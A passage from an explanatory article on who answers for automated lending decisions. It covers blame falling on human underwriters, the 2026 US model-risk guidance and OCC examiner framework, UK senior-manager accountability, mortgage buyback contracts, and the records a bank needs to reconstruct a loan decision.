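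That person could have done a simple calculation. Suppose comparing the income with the applicant's bank account costs $2 a file, or $12,000 a month. Suppose also that 30 loans a month rest on misread payslips, and that the ten that default cost the bank $54,000 while the other 20 earn it $12,000. Refusing all 30 would save the bank $42,000, so the check would pay for itself even if it caught only a third of the errors. But if one team owns the document software and another owns the score, neither may think to do this calculation.

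The bank may be able to recover money from the vendor under their contract, but it can't send the customer or an examiner to the vendor for answers. Peter Idziak, a mortgage lawyer quoted in Sexton's (2026) *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, gives mortgage brokers the same warning about underwriting tools they buy.

### The moral crumple zone

Of everyone in the table, the underwriter is the easiest to blame. Elish, an anthropologist, named this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

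One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed. Another is the 2009 crash of an Air France flight in the Atlantic. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane.

Neither case involves lending, but the roofer's underwriter is in a similar position. The underwriter didn't choose the referral band or the number of files, but answers for the hardest applications the bank receives. If 15% of the 900 loans that underwriters approved in the example month default, 135 bad loans will have an underwriter's name on them. The 240 bad loans from the software will have no name on them, so a manager who sorts losses by signer will find only underwriters.

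Somebody has to be responsible for an automated loan decision, or nobody will act. When people in seven roles share a decision, each can blame another, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. If the software starts misreading payslips on a Friday afternoon, someone needs the authority to switch it off without waiting for a committee. By the plaintiffs' account, Wells Fargo took five years to end its fee errors after finding the first, a delay that a named owner would have had to explain.

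These arguments conflict only if the reviewer is the only person named in the file. A bank can also name whoever controls each part of the system, and hold reviewers responsible only for what they could see and change. An underwriter who had fifteen minutes for the roofer's file and skipped the tax returns would be at fault. With 40 files in the queue, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the workload.

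### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. It recommends that banks name the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life, from development through validation to monitoring, and watch for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them. The checkers need expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed.

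The guidance isn't enforceable in itself. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice, but the second ground may be getting harder to use. According to the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), the agency finalized a rule on unsafe or unsound practices in August. The version regulators proposed in October 2025 would mostly limit the term to practices likely to do material harm to a bank's finances. A fault that wrongly refused 25 people a month would do far less financial harm than that. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticizing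 banks.

The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which had criticized banks for overriding scores too often (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The guidance has two exclusions that matter for lending. It doesn't count fixed rules as models if they have no statistical or economic theory behind them, so a policy rule that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy may fall outside it, even if that rule turns away more people than the score does. It also leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing.

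Suppose a large bank uses a language model to read payslips and a conventional model to score applicants. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the language model, which was the source of the error in the caretaker's loan. The guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, though, so a validator could still count misread payslips as a weakness of the scoring model. If the language model recommended approvals directly, its errors would not pass through a model the guidance covers, and the bank would have to set its own controls. Lending law would still apply, including the duty to give accurate reasons for a refusal.

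American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out these problems themselves. The simplest solution is for a bank to apply the principles of SR 26-2 to its language models anyway, and test the document reader and the score as one system.

In April the regulators said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC's list of bulletins up to 2 December 2026 does not include one, so they apparently have not issued it yet.

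### What examiners asked in 2026

Examiners started asking questions without it. In June, The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, from unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. Examiners also wanted to know:

- whether the bank has a "kill switch" for shutting a system down
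- who has the authority to intervene
- how the bank checks its vendors and their subcontractors
- whether it could leave a vendor after a security breach.

By October, the questions also covered Chinese-developed technology and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

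Smaller banks are more likely to deal with state examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, including generative AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC now calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, and lists credit decisions among the uses covered. It suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives them, and how closely people oversee them, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced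 model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. An underwriter who signs refusals in twenty seconds is only nominally in the loop. The OCC also suggests that boards and senior managers identify an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI.

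These are suggestions to examiners. Banks don't have to assess themselves against them, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). In practice, though, banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority said in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) that people should check AI credit assessments at several points, not just at the end. A check at the document stage could have caught the problem with the caretaker's income, which looked normal by the time the system scored the loan.

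### Named managers and mortgage contracts

The UK decides in advance who will answer. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine the manager personally if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, has also expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make one senior manager responsible for model risk.

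Using a vendor doesn't relieve a manager of responsibility. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a computer system that a sister company had built, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly.

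What counts as reasonable steps is less clear for a credit model. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main UK regulator, to publish guidance by the end of the year on what it expects of senior managers whose firms use AI.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy American mortgages, hold lenders responsible by contract. A lender that sells them a loan promises that it meets the buyer's rules, and may have to buy it back if it doesn't, whether a person or a program made the mistake. Since March 2026, Freddie Mac's guide has also required lenders that use AI or machine learning on its loans to have written policies for managing the risks and to make clear who is responsible for carrying them out.

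The risk of having to buy back a loan gives the lender a strong reason to find errors in the loans it makes, but not in its refusals. Fannie Mae also releases lenders from part of the promise when its own software has validated a borrower's income with data from an approved vendor. If that income turns out to be wrong, much of the loss falls on Fannie Mae, so the lender has less reason to check.

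### What a decision record has to hold

Neither approach can assign responsibility for a loan unless the bank can reconstruct the decision. For the two bad loans, the records would need at least this:

| Entry | Example | Whose part it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The versions of the score and the document reader in use that day, and who approved each | Developer, validator |
| Inputs and their sources | Caretaker's income of $9,200, with an image of the payslip | Vendor, business owner |
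| Score, cut-off and rules fired | Caretaker: 3% against a cut-off of 10%, no policy rule broken | Business owner |
| Reason for referral | Roofer: score just past the cut-off | Business owner |
| Reviewer | Roofer: the underwriter's name, the documents opened, the time spent and that day's caseload | Underwriter, and whoever set the workload |
| Reason for override | Roofer: "busy summer expected", with no document to support it | Underwriter |

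A bank is most likely to leave out the underwriter's caseload and the documents the underwriter opened, although these entries would protect a careful underwriter. Without them, the roofer's file records only the underwriter's name and the bad decision.

Language models make the first two entries harder to keep. A vendor may update a model without changing its name, and the same version can return different figures for the same payslip. The bank therefore has to store the original figure and the instructions the model received, because processing the document again may not reproduce a mistake.

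Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep consumer application records for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision, but a loan can default after the lender is allowed to discard them. Earnest's settlement requires it to keep records for four years. Keeping all records for the life of the loan would solve this problem for approvals, but privacy law may limit how long a bank can keep data on people it refused.

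Some lenders may prefer to keep fewer records. Idziak told Sexton that AI tools now produce records that brokers never used to have, such as transcripts of every call, and that a regulator might ask for them all and search them with its own AI.
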